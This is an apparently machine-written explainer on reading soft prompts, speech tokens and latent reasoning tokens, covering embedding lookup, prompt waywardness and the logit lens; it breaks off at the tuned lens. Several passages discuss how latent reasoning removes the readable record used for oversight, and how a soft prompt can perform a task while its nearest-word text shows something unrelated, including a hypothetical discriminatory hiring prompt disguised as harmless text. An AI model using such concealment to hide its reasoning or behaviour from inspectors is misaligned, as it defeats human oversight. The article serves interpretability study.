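# Reading soft prompts, speech tokens and latent reasoning tokens inside language models

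## What are soft prompts, speech tokens and latent reasoning tokens?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time. It first converts each piece of text into a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers, using a lookup step, and then computes only on vectors. Developers can also give the model vectors that don't come from this lookup. They can produce these by training, by encoding a sound recording, or by sending the model's own internal output back to its input, and the model will process them alongside the words. A *non-text token* is a position in the input sequence whose vector doesn't represent a word or word piece of written text.

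A *soft prompt* is a short sequence of such vectors, trained to make an otherwise unchanged model do a task. A *speech token* carries encoded audio. A *latent reasoning token* is an internal vector that the model feeds back to itself as its next input instead of writing out part of its reasoning. Reading any of them means stating in words what information the vector carries. How hard this is depends a good deal on how the vector was produced.

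### How text passes through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 still used in many experiments, has about 50,000 vocabulary items, and Llama 3 has about 128,000. The *embedding matrix* holds one row of numbers for each item, and the model looks up the row for each token, which turns a text of t tokens into t vectors. The length of a row, called the width of the model, is 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

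The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest GPT-2 and 32 in the Llama model. Each layer computes a new vector for every position, using the old vector at that position and, through a mechanism called attention, the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at one position after one layer is a *hidden state*, usually written $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for position i and layer ℓ. Because of attention, the hidden state at the word "bank" can differ between a sentence about rivers and one about loans, although the embedding matrix has only one row for the word.

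Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, put the whole process into two equations:

$$H_t = \text{Transformer}(E_t), \qquad p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

$E_t$ is the sequence of embeddings up to position $t$. $H_t$ contains the last layer's hidden states for those positions, and $h_t$ is the hidden state at position $t$. The *unembedding matrix* $W$ turns $h_t$ into a score for each vocabulary item. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. To write a sentence, the model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the input, looks up its row in the embedding matrix and runs again.

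A language model uses its vocabulary only to look up embeddings at the start and to score tokens at the end. The layers in between accept any vector of the right width, whether or not it is a row of the embedding matrix, which is why non-text tokens work.

Much of the work on reading them relies on two operations. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). *Patching* copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another to test whether the output changes. For example, in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) run a model on one problem, then on a partner problem with a different answer, and then on the partner problem again with a hidden state from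 the first run copied in. If the output moves back towards the first answer, that hidden state influenced it.

### Soft prompts

Users normally steer a language model by placing a written prompt (an instruction or a few worked examples) before the input, without changing the model's weights. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) also keeps the weights fixed, but replaces the written prompt with trainable vectors, called a soft prompt. For an input of n tokens and a model of width e, the embedding lookup gives an n × e matrix $X_e$. The soft prompt is a p × e matrix $P_e$. The model processes the concatenation $[P_e; X_e]$ as though the rows of $P_e$ had also come from the embedding matrix.

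Training uses ordinary labelled examples. For each one, the training procedure computes how a small change to every number in the prompt would change the probability of the correct output, and adjusts the numbers accordingly. In symbols it maximises

$$\Pr_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y \mid [P; X])$$

where X is the input, Y the correct output, θ the model's own weights and $\theta_P$ the numbers in the prompt. Only $\theta_P$ moves. Gradient descent of this kind cannot be applied directly to a written prompt, since there is no small step from the word "sort" to the word "classify". A soft prompt has no such restriction, and its vectors can end up far from any word.

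Lester and colleagues compared three sets of starting values for a soft prompt's vectors: random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common vocabulary items, and the embeddings of the task's class labels (for a sentiment task, "positive" and "negative"). Class labels worked best in small models, but the differences vanished at 11 billion parameters. The researchers also varied the prompt's length from 1 to 150 vectors. Most models needed more than one vector to do well, and going beyond 20 brought only marginal gains, but the largest model gave strong results even with one. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English-language understanding tasks, soft prompts for that model matched the quality of retraining all its weights.

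The frozen model limits what a soft prompt can do. The T5 models in these experiments had learned to fill gaps in text marked with special symbols, and on many tasks no soft prompt could get some mid-sized versions to output a valid class label. Lester and colleagues fixed this by training the models for up to 100,000 more steps on ordinary text continuation before training any prompt. This suggests that a soft prompt brings out behaviour the model can already produce and teaches it little new behaviour.

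Soft prompts are tiny compared with the models they steer. Five vectors for the 11-billion-parameter T5 contain 20,480 numbers. In *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026) train prompts of 20 vectors for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so a prompt has 81,920, or about one for every 100,000 weights in the model. One of their tasks is to sort sentences into music, films, books, art and software, using 400 of 500 labelled sentences for training. Across their classification tasks, all with five labels, the trained prompts reached an average test accuracy of about 74 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The label names appear only as target outputs during training, so afterwards the 20 vectors must be what steers the model towards those five words.

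### Speech tokens

A tokeniser can use the spaces and spelling in written text. Speech is a continuous waveform, and the survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) points out that its words are not separate from the speaker's voice and other acoustic properties. Every speech model therefore begins with an encoder, a network that converts the waveform into a sequence of feature vectors, often 50 a second. Some developers then sort these vectors into a limited set of discrete units and treat each unit as a vocabulary item, while others keep the vectors continuous and project them into the language model. According to the survey, models that generate speech mostly use discrete units, and text models that only take speech as input mostly use continuous vectors.

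**Discrete units.** Many of these systems take their features from HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021), an encoder trained on recordings without transcripts. Training starts by grouping short stretches of audio with k-means clustering, which assigns each stretch's feature vector to the nearest of a fixed number of centres. The network then learns to predict the cluster labels for hidden parts of the recording. These labels need to be consistent, but they don't need to describe the sounds well. The base version uses 100 clusters of simple acoustic measurements in the first round, then 500 clusters of features from the sixth layer of the first-round network (*k2SSL*, 2024).

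Developers can cluster the features of such an encoder and number the clusters, which turns a recording into a string of unit numbers. Adding these units to a language model takes little work. In the SmolLM-based models of *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025), which range from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the only change to the architecture is a larger vocabulary. Each unit gets its own row in the embedding matrix, and training continues with the usual objective of predicting the next token. The model therefore processes a discrete speech unit like any other vocabulary item, but the unit has no spelling, so a reader who looks up its label finds only a cluster number.

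In *Spirit LM*, Nguyen, Muller and colleagues (2024) added 501 HuBERT units to the vocabulary of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They encoded speech at 25 units a second, so each unit covers 40 milliseconds, and merged immediate repetitions of the same unit. Some of their training data switches between text and speech within a sentence. For "the cat sat on the mat", the model might receive "the cat" as text, then a speech marker and the numbered units for the spoken words "sat on", then a text marker and "the mat". They hypothesized that this *interleaving* would help the model align speech and text.

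*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) describes how developers build these sequences. They start with a timed transcript, assign each word to speech or text, and replace the speech words with their speech units. Training never includes transcribing a spoken passage, so if the written form of a spoken word appears in the model's hidden states, the model did not learn it by being trained directly on transcription.

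The choice of units also limits what anyone could later read from them. HuBERT units capture the sounds of words well but tone of voice poorly, so Nguyen and colleagues built an expressive version. It adds 12.5 pitch tokens a second, from a set of 64, and one style token a second, from a set of 100.

**Continuous features.** Other systems skip the clustering. *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025) describes the general design. A speech encoder produces features, a small trained network called a modality adapter turns them into vectors that resemble embeddings, and the system places these vectors next to the embeddings of a written prompt. Developers often freeze both the encoder and the language model.

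The adapter usually has to shorten the sequence and change the width of the vectors. In *Speech Discrete Tokens or Continuous Features?* (2025), it joins every k consecutive feature vectors into one long vector, which reduces T vectors to T/k, and a single linear layer then maps these to the language model's width. The captioning system in *Whisper-AuT* (2026) averages neighbouring pairs instead, so thirty seconds of sound fill 750 positions. Its encoder, from the speech recogniser Whisper, produces vectors of 1,280 numbers, and a linear adapter maps them to the 3,584 that Qwen2.5-7B requires.

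*Voxtral* (2025) compresses more, from 50 vectors a second to 12.5. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) keeps that rate, with one vector for every 80 milliseconds of audio, and runs one step of text generation for each vector that arrives. At an ordinary speaking rate of two or three words a second, a word spans four to six positions, with boundaries at fixed time intervals regardless of where words start or end.

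Continuous speech tokens pose a different problem for interpretation than discrete ones. A model with 501 discrete units has only 501 possible speech vectors at its input, so one could in principle study each of them. Continuous vectors practically never repeat. The same word produces a different vector when another speaker says it, or when the same speaker repeats it a minute later.

Images also enter language models as continuous vectors. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) describe the common recipe in *LATENTLENS*, in which a vision encoder turns image patches into vectors, a projection maps these to the language model's width, and the results are placed before the text embeddings. In their controlled experiments, they trained only the projection, a three-layer network. They also developed LatentLens, which labels a hidden state with the most similar hidden states of words in real sentences.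 Sternberg and colleagues have since applied it to speech tokens.

### Latent reasoning tokens

Soft prompts and speech tokens come from outside the model, while latent reasoning tokens are produced by the model as it works on a problem.

Language models solve multi-step problems better when they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a practice called *explicit chain of thought*. Each written token passes through the vocabulary: the model turns its last hidden state into scores, picks one item, and continues from that item's row in the embedding matrix. Whatever else the hidden state contained does not travel along this path, although later positions can still reach it through attention. Latent reasoning removes the detour through the vocabulary. In the notation of Aswal and colleagues,

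$$h_t = F_\theta\big(E(x), e^{\text{lat}}_{1:t}\big)_{\text{last}}, \qquad e^{\text{lat}}_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

The model $F_\theta$ takes the embeddings of the question, $E(x)$, and the latent inputs so far, $e^{\text{lat}}_{1:t}$, and produces $h_t$, the hidden state of the last layer at the last position. A function $g$ converts $h_t$ into the next input vector. After a set number of rounds, the model returns to ordinary text and writes the answer. Special tokens mark the start and end of the latent stretch.

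Most of the interpretability work concerns two methods, Coconut and CODI. In Coconut (Hao and colleagues), g is the identity, so $h_t$ itself becomes the next input. This does not destabilise the model, partly because the final normalisation layer has already limited the vector's size. In CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), g is a small trained two-layer network followed by normalisation. Removing this network lowers CODI's accuracy by only about one percentage point. The two methods differ more in how they are trained.

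**How Coconut learns.** No data set contains the "correct" latent vectors, so training has to start from written reasoning. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) give a typical problem in which Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution for her total time is 10 × 3 = 30, then 5 × 8 = 40, then 30 + 40 = 70.

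A Coconut model first learns to write all the steps of such solutions. In the next stage, two latent tokens replace the first equation in the training example, and the model still writes the other two equations and the answer. Then four latent tokens replace the first two equations, and six replace all three. A final stage keeps the six latent tokens and removes any steps still written out in longer solutions. For the logic puzzles in the same paper, Hao and colleagues use one latent token per step and six stages, so the model again ends up with six latent tokens.

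The training loss counts only the text after the latent tokens. As Hao and colleagues stress, this trains a latent token to help predict later text rather than to encode the equation it replaced. The vector that replaces 10 × 3 = 30 may contain the number 30, or something else the model can use to get to 70.

Training in stages is essential. On GSM8k, a test set of school mathematics problems, a GPT-2 model trained this way answered 34.1 per cent correctly. The same architecture trained on six latent tokens from the start scored 14.4 per cent, below the 16.5 per cent of a model that answers without reasoning. Explicit chain of thought scored 42.9 per cent.

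**How CODI learns.** Shen and colleagues suspected that the stages were also a weakness, because a model can forget in one stage what it learned in an earlier one. CODI has a single stage with two tasks, and one model does both. As "teacher" it learns to write the reasoning steps and the answer. As "student" it goes through six latent tokens and then learns to write the answer. A third term ties the tasks together:

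$$L = \alpha L_T + \beta L_S + \gamma D, \qquad D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \lvert \text{sg}(t_l) - s_l \rvert$$

Here $L_T$ and $L_S$ measure the prediction errors on the teacher's and the student's task, and α, β and γ set the weight of each term. D compares the teacher's hidden state $t_l$ with the student's hidden state $s_l$ across all M layers, but only at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". sg stops the gradient on the teacher's side, so this term pulls the student towards the teacher and not the reverse. At the colon, the teacher has already processed the written steps, while the student must reach nearly the same hidden states with only the question and its six latent tokens.

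GPT-2 trained with CODI scored 43.7 per cent on GSM8k, against 44.1 per cent for explicit chain of thought in the same experiments, but only 24.5 per cent without this comparison. Shen and colleagues also cut the final reasoning step from the training examples. When they left it in, accuracy fell to 31.7 per cent, which is consistent with their worry that the teacher would simply copy the result of that step to the colon and give the student little to learn from.

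With the larger Llama-3.2-1B, CODI fell further behind written reasoning, scoring 55.6 per cent against 61.6. Dilgren and Wiegreffe later measured 33.1 per cent for Coconut and 42.2 for CODI on GPT-2, close to the published figures, though they used the CODI developers' trained model instead of training their own.

Six is now the usual number of latent tokens. Shen and colleagues varied the number and found that accuracy peaked at six for both methods, which they attributed to the typical number of steps in the data. The six tokens and two markers take up eight positions, compared with an average of about 25 tokens for the written solutions, and answers came roughly 2.7 times faster. The models are small by current standards. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) uses versions of both methods built on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B.

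Coconut trains its latent tokens through the text that follows them, and CODI trains its latent tokens through the answer and the hidden states at the colon before it. Neither method gives an individual latent token its own target, so there is no label against which to check a reading of, for example, the third token. The nearest substitute is the written solution to the problem, but the model may have solved it differently.

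### Why read them

Written prompts, transcripts and reasoning steps leave a record that people can inspect, and each of these non-text tokens removes one.

A developer can review a written prompt from someone else before using it, but a soft prompt for the same job is a list of 81,920 numbers. Testing it on examples shows only how the model behaves on those examples. Older speech systems use one system to transcribe the audio, a text model to write a reply, and a third system to speak it. The transcript shows what the text model received. A model that takes speech tokens directly leaves no such transcript, so when it gives a wrong answer, a user cannot easily tell whether it misrecognized the words or recognized them correctly but got the facts wrong.

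The loss is greatest for reasoning. A person monitoring a Coconut model on the puzzle problem sees the question, six vectors and the number 70. Aswal and colleagues call visible reasoning the main record available for monitoring and oversight. Dilgren and Wiegreffe add that users rely on it to judge how far to trust an answer, even though written steps do not always reflect how a model reached its result. If the vectors could be reliably put into words, people would recover some of that record.

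## Why does looking up the nearest word fail?

The most direct way to put such a vector into words is *embedding lookup*, which finds the vocabulary items whose vectors are most similar to it. Krojer and colleagues call this method EmbeddingLens. It works in part for image tokens but has worked poorly for soft prompts.

Take a soft prompt of 20 vectors. For the vector v at the first position, the procedure computes the cosine similarity between v and every row $e_w$ of the embedding matrix, sorts the vocabulary by the result and keeps the top item:

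$$\text{label}(v) = \arg\max_{w} \frac{v \cdot e_w}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert e_w \rVert}$$

It does the same at the other 19 positions. The reader then joins the 20 words and checks whether they form an instruction. Some researchers use the inner product or the straight-line distance instead of cosine similarity.

The lookup is exact for ordinary text at the input, because the vector for "cat" is the row for "cat" and the similarity is 1. For any other vector it still returns a word, since some row always scores highest, but the word alone doesn't show whether the match was close. Krojer and colleagues also point out that the labels are always single vocabulary items, many of them word fragments, and that the reference rows stay the same whichever layer a hidden state comes from.

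In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) use two criteria to judge a reading of a soft prompt as words. *Faithfulness* means that the words capture what the vectors do, and *scrutability* means that a person can understand the words. One test of faithfulness is to replace each vector with its nearest word, run the task again and see how much performance changes. They measure scrutability by perplexity, which is how improbable a word sequence is according to another language model, here GPT-2 XL. They report that ordinary soft prompts fail on both criteria, since the nearest words are gibberish and a prompt made of those words loses the soft prompt's entire gain.

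### What the nearest words look like

The lookup worked better when Lester and colleagues ran it on their T5 prompts in 2021. The five nearest neighbours of a single vector tended to be closely related words, such as "Technology", "technology" and "technologies", or "entirely", "completely" and "100%". Random vectors from the same space showed no such grouping. However, most vectors in their default set-up started out as the embeddings of real words, so part of the grouping may be left over from those initial values.

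Class labels also appeared among the neighbours. If a vector started as the embedding of a label, that label was often still a neighbour after training, which could just mean that the vector hadn't moved far. But labels also appeared in prompts that started from random numbers, usually as neighbours of several vectors at once, so training must have moved those vectors towards the labels. Topic words appeared too. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions, about a fifth of them on nature or science, and prompts for it often had "science", "technology" and "engineering" as neighbours.

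The nearest words, read in order, did not form a readable prompt or describe the task. In prompts of 100 vectors, several positions often shared the same nearest words.

The lookup does worse in a more recent example. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a prompt of four vectors for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. The prompt was trained to match the model's behaviour under the written instruction "Be concise.", and it closed 97 per cent of the gap in output probabilities, so its effect is known. Its nearest words were "London", a Bengali word for "of individuals", a Chinese character for "to intimidate" and a Korean word for "became", all at a cosine similarity of about 0.09.

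Chance alone would give about the same number. In a space of d dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions typically has a magnitude of around $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.02 for this model's 2,560 dimensions. The highest of about 262,000 such comparisons, one for each item in Gemma's vocabulary, should be near 0.09. Real embeddings aren't random directions, so this is a rough estimate, but the match gives no reason to think that "London" has anything to do with the prompt.

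### Prompt waywardness

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, asked whether someone could choose the nearest words in advance. Write $\ell(p; D)$ for the loss of a frozen model M on data set D with soft prompt p, $p_c^*$ for the best soft prompt of the same length, and proj(p) for the text that lookup returns. Their hypothesis is that for every prompt length L, model M and data set D there is a small Δ such that, for *any* text $p_d$ of L tokens, some soft prompt $\tilde{p}_c$ satisfies

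$$\left| \ell(\tilde{p}_c; D^{\text{test}}) - \ell(p_c^*; D^{\text{test}}) \right| < \Delta \quad \text{and} \quad \text{proj}(\tilde{p}_c) = p_d$$

For any task and any text, there is a soft prompt that does the task almost as well as the best one, but looking up its nearest words returns the chosen text. This is true even if the text is irrelevant to the task or contradicts it.

To find such prompts, they added a penalty to ordinary prompt training:

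$$\ell'(p_c) = \ell(p_c; D) + \gamma \, \frac{\lVert p_c - E(p_d) \rVert_2^2}{L}$$

Training starts from $E(p_d)$, the embeddings of the chosen text. The loss moves the vectors to where they solve the task, while the penalty keeps them close to the chosen words. With γ = 0 this is ordinary prompt training. With a very large γ, training reproduces the chosen text, and accuracy is poor. They found that γ = 0.01 was a reasonable compromise for every task.

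They tested five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) with 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from the Pile, a large collection of training text. For each text, they trained one prompt with the penalty and one of the same length without it, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The last column below gives the word overlap (F1) between the chosen text and the text that lookup returned, where 100 means the same words.

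| Task | Accuracy without penalty (%) | Accuracy with penalty (%) | Word overlap with chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| TREC (type of answer) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One of these prompts sorted news articles with 89.2 per cent accuracy, but looking up its nearest words returned, word for word, an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt graded film reviews, but its nearest words formed a line of C++ code.

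Some examples matched their text less exactly. Among these, the out-of-place word in the film-review prompts was often "terrible", so "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and the out-of-place words in the news prompts included "Category" and "Messi". Lookup can evidently reveal traces of the task where a vector has moved far enough, much as Lester and colleagues saw with class labels.

When Khashabi and colleagues tied prompts to hand-written descriptions of the actual task, the average relative loss of accuracy was about 1.5 per cent, the same as for irrelevant texts. Prompt length made more difference, with the overlap staying below 60 for four vectors and nearly complete from 14 vectors on. Larger models lost less accuracy on SST-2: 1.2 per cent in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

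The experiment shows that such prompts exist for these tasks and this family of models. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces them, because developers normally train prompts without adding a penalty. But it means that a plausible nearest-word text is no evidence of what a prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues describe a company that sells a prompt for ranking job applications. The prompt discriminates against a minority, but the company shows its customers a harmless text obtained by lookup.

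Something similar happens in models that connect text and images. Trabucco, Gurinas and colleagues (2025), in *Wayward Concepts in Multimodal Models*, trained 4,800 vectors, each of which acts as a new word for one of 40 visual concepts. They used three models, one that generates images (Stable Diffusion 2.1), one that detects objects and one that classifies pictures. Each vector v started at the embedding of an existing word, the anchor a, and had to stay near it:

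$$\frac{\lVert v - e_a \rVert_2}{\min_{w \neq a} \lVert e_w - e_a \rVert_2} \le \delta$$

δ limits how far the vector can move from its anchor word, as a fraction of the distance from the anchor to the closest other word. At δ = 0.5 the vector can move at most half that distance, so the anchor remains its nearest word. Performance levelled off at this value, and anchors unrelated to the concept worked as well as the concept's own name. One vector whose nearest word was "cat" made Stable Diffusion draw a vase.

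Trabucco and colleagues compare the learned offsets to adversarial perturbations, small changes to an input that make a network produce a wrong output. As part of their evidence, they moved vectors between models, using a linear map fitted between each pair's embedding spaces on more than 40,000 shared words. Ordinary words left out of the fit worked almost as well after the move in nearly every case, but the trained vectors lost much of their effect. If a trained vector encoded "black Labrador" in the way a word does, the map should have preserved its effect.

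Prompts can transfer better between closely related models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) uses one to three trained vectors to adapt a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to detect objects in specialised images. The same vectors, loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, raised that model's detection score by 0.8 points. This small gain suggests that some learned vectors can work in more than one model.

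### Vectors far from the vocabulary

In the waywardness experiments, the penalty or the constraint kept the vectors near words. Without such a restriction, soft prompts may not stay near words. In *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023) found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space distinct from those containing natural language, and warned that comparing them directly with words may mislead.

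The Gemma prompt showed the same separation in the model's hidden states. The test used sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a model's hidden states on ordinary text from a small number of features. At layer 17, the rebuilding error was roughly 50 times as large for the conciseness prompt as for random tokens. A prompt that made the model answer in Spanish lay much closer to ordinary text, so the distance depends on the task.

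For latent reasoning tokens, the evidence is a set of plots in *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025). Zhang, Tang and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the vocabulary embeddings of Llama 3 8B and the latent tokens of Coconut to three dimensions. The latent tokens' vectors overlapped with the vocabulary embeddings before the model processed anything, but lay far from them after the latent steps, both with and without Coconut training. The researchers conclude that the tokens are mostly placeholders, partly because altering them in separate experiments had little effect on the output.

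The plots alone don't support that conclusion. They show only three dimensions out of 4,096, so they can miss a great deal. A Coconut latent token is also a last-layer hidden state, which the model normally uses to produce its output, so there is no reason for it to resemble a row of the input table, even when it encodes an ordinary word. The model without Coconut training showed the same displacement, which fits this explanation. The plots are a good reason not to use embedding lookup on these tokens, but they don't show whether a token contains, for example, the result of a sum.

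### Readable prompts and effective prompts

Even a perfectly faithful lookup might return nonsense, because the words that steer a model best may not be words a person would write. Patel and colleagues examined this with RLPrompt, which trains a small network to propose prompts made of real words and rewards it for accuracy on a task. They used DistilGPT-2, a very small model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They then added a reward for low perplexity and varied its weight.

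With accuracy as the only goal, the best five-word prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which reached 81 per cent. Adding a slight weight on perplexity gave "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely", which was hardly any clearer and reached 71 per cent. With perplexity as the only goal, accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and a 15-word prompt consisted of "Options" followed by "Info" over and over. Repetition is easy to predict, so it scores well on perplexity without being readable. The trade-off was milder when the task was to rewrite Yelp reviews in another style, where lowering perplexity reduced the content score by about 10 per cent and made individual words easier to understand.

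Patel and colleagues also tried to keep a soft prompt on real words throughout training. The method, PEZ, stores a continuous vector but measures the loss at its nearest word. On BoolQ with the smallest T5, it reached 38 per cent, the same as no prompt, compared with 62 per cent for an ordinary soft prompt. They attribute this to the method failing to converge. Their results therefore show that prompts that are both readable and effective are hard to find, but don't prove that none exist.

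### Which explanations hold up?

The least disputed explanation is that neither the training loss for a soft prompt nor Coconut's contains a term that rewards a vector for being close to a word. Adding such a term doesn't fix the lookup. Khashabi and colleagues used a penalty that brought the vectors close to words, but the words were whichever ones the researchers had picked.

It is also well established that many different vectors can perform the same task. The points closer to one word than to any other form a region around that word. Khashabi and colleagues prove that infinitely many soft prompts therefore map to the same text, and the experiments on GPT-2 and the image models show that such regions contain good solutions to unrelated tasks. The explanations for this are conjecture. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that a deep network can respond very differently to small changes in its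 input, and the smaller loss of accuracy in larger models fits this. Patel and colleagues suggest that a model may behave erratically between the embeddings of real words because its original training includes only those embeddings.

Lookup also treats each position separately, so it would miss an instruction that several vectors encode jointly. There is little evidence that this happens. Lester and colleagues thought the repeated nearest neighbours in their long prompts might reflect spare capacity, or difficulty assigning information to a particular position. Joint encoding can't fully explain why lookup fails, because each learned visual concept occupies a single vector and lookup fails on those too.

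Looking up the nearest word may also fail because no text has the same effect as the soft prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which soft prompts changed a network's internal activations in ways that real tokens cannot. The soft prompts worked even in untrained networks, where words have no meaning yet. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained soft prompts to make a frozen model imitate a version of itself that had gone through reinforcement learning. On mathematics, one prompt closed 86.8 per cent of the gap between the two models' output probabilities, mainly by making the frozen model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to do the same closed at most 2.1 per cent. A correct description of a soft prompt can therefore fail the substitution test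 for faithfulness, because the text may not reproduce what the vectors do.

Finally, the embedding matrix holds words without context and has no row for a half-finished calculation, though it is less certain how much of the failure this explains. In one suggestive experiment, Trabucco and colleagues took a vector that started at "strawberry" and was trained to represent a sombrero, then generated images from it using only the first few layers of Stable Diffusion's text encoder. The images showed strawberries. The sombrero appeared only when they included the later layers, up to the 24th. "Strawberry" was therefore a fair description of the vector at the input, before the layers turned it into the concept it was trained to produce.

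## What do the logit lens and comparison with words in context reveal?

Embedding lookup compares every vector with the same table of isolated words. The logit lens and LatentLens follow the same procedure with different tables. Krojer and colleagues write all three methods in one form. Each starts with a set of candidate descriptions, and each description $d_j$ has a reference vector $r_j$. To label a hidden state h, the reader then takes three steps:

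1. Score h against every reference vector with a similarity function f, so that $s_j = f(h, r_j)$.
2. Keep the k reference vectors with the highest scores.
3. Return their descriptions.

In embedding lookup, the reference vectors are the rows of the embedding matrix and f is cosine similarity. In the *logit lens*, the reference vectors are the rows of the unembedding matrix and f is the inner product. In *LatentLens*, the reference vectors are hidden states that the model produced for words in real sentences, and f is again cosine similarity.

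The choice of table matters because a word's input vector identifies a word the model has received, while its output vector has to give a high score when that word should come next.

A toy example shows how much the answers can differ. The model has three-dimensional vectors and a vocabulary of four words, and the hidden state h = (2, 1, 2) has length 3.

| Word | Input vector | Cosine similarity with h | Output vector | Inner product with h |
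|---|---|---|---|---|
| couch | (2, 0, 1) | 0.89 | (0, 1, 0) | 1 |
| sofa | (1, 0, 0) | 0.67 | (0, 1, −1) | −1 |
| potato | (0, 1, 0) | 0.33 | (1, 0, 1) | 4 |
| the | (0, 2, −1) | 0.00 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |

Embedding lookup labels h "couch", with "sofa" second. The logit lens labels it "potato", which gets a probability of 84 per cent when softmax is applied to the four scores. Both labels are reasonable, because the vector resembles the input for "couch" and the model would continue with "potato" if it stopped here.

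### The logit lens

A model normally applies its unembedding matrix W only after the last layer. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, applied it to the hidden states of earlier layers in GPT-2:

$$p_i^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\big(W \, \text{Norm}(h_i^{(\ell)})\big)$$

Norm is the model's final normalisation step, and the result is a probability for every vocabulary item at position i and layer ℓ.

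This can work because each layer of a transformer adds an update to the vector it receives. If $F_m$ is the update from layer m and L is the last layer, then

$$h^{(L)} = h^{(\ell)} + \sum_{m=\ell}^{L-1} F_m(h^{(m)})$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the remaining layers' updates to zero, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It therefore assumes that an early hidden state already uses the same directions as the output step, and that the remaining layers only refine it. But a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same outputs, in which case the lens would return nonsense.

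The assumption held fairly well in GPT-2. Nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer version on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense, the next ones gave words of the right type, and the middle layers were often close to the final prediction. For example, an early reading after "model with 175" was "million". The next word in the abstract is "billion", and the model's final prediction was a comma. The readings almost never resembled the input word, even though GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output.

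The lens can miss information that the model is using, as another of the blog's examples shows. In a text that contains the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became prominent in the readings only in the last few layers. To copy the word, the model must have carried information about the first "plasma" through the middle layers. A word's absence from a reading is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks information about it.

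For non-text tokens, the larger problem is that the logit lens predicts what comes next, while the reader wants to know what the token represents. Krojer and colleagues showed this with images of written words, where the correct label is known. At an image token showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" and the logit lens returned "so potato". At other positions, the logit lens correctly predicted the next word in the picture. These are sensible continuations, but they don't describe what the tokens show.

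The logit lens also works best near the output, where few updates remain to be added. Its labels are single vocabulary items, so "belfry" can come out as "b", "elf" or "ry". Late readings have a further drawback, which *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) raises about image tokens. If a meaningful word appears only after many layers, the logit lens can't show whether the vision encoder supplied that meaning or the language model added it in those layers.

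Latent reasoning tokens suit the logit lens better in one respect, because a Coconut token is already a last-layer hidden state and so no updates from later layers are missing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe cite preliminary evidence that the results of intermediate steps appear among the lens's top five words.

### Learned corrections and probes

The logit lens works poorly on some other models. Belrose and colleagues found that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers.

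They also measured whether the lens favours certain words regardless of the text. They averaged the probability that the lens assigned to each vocabulary item over many positions, did the same for the model's final output, and calculated the divergence between the two distributions. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size.

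Their remedy, the *tuned lens*, applies a learned correction before the output step:

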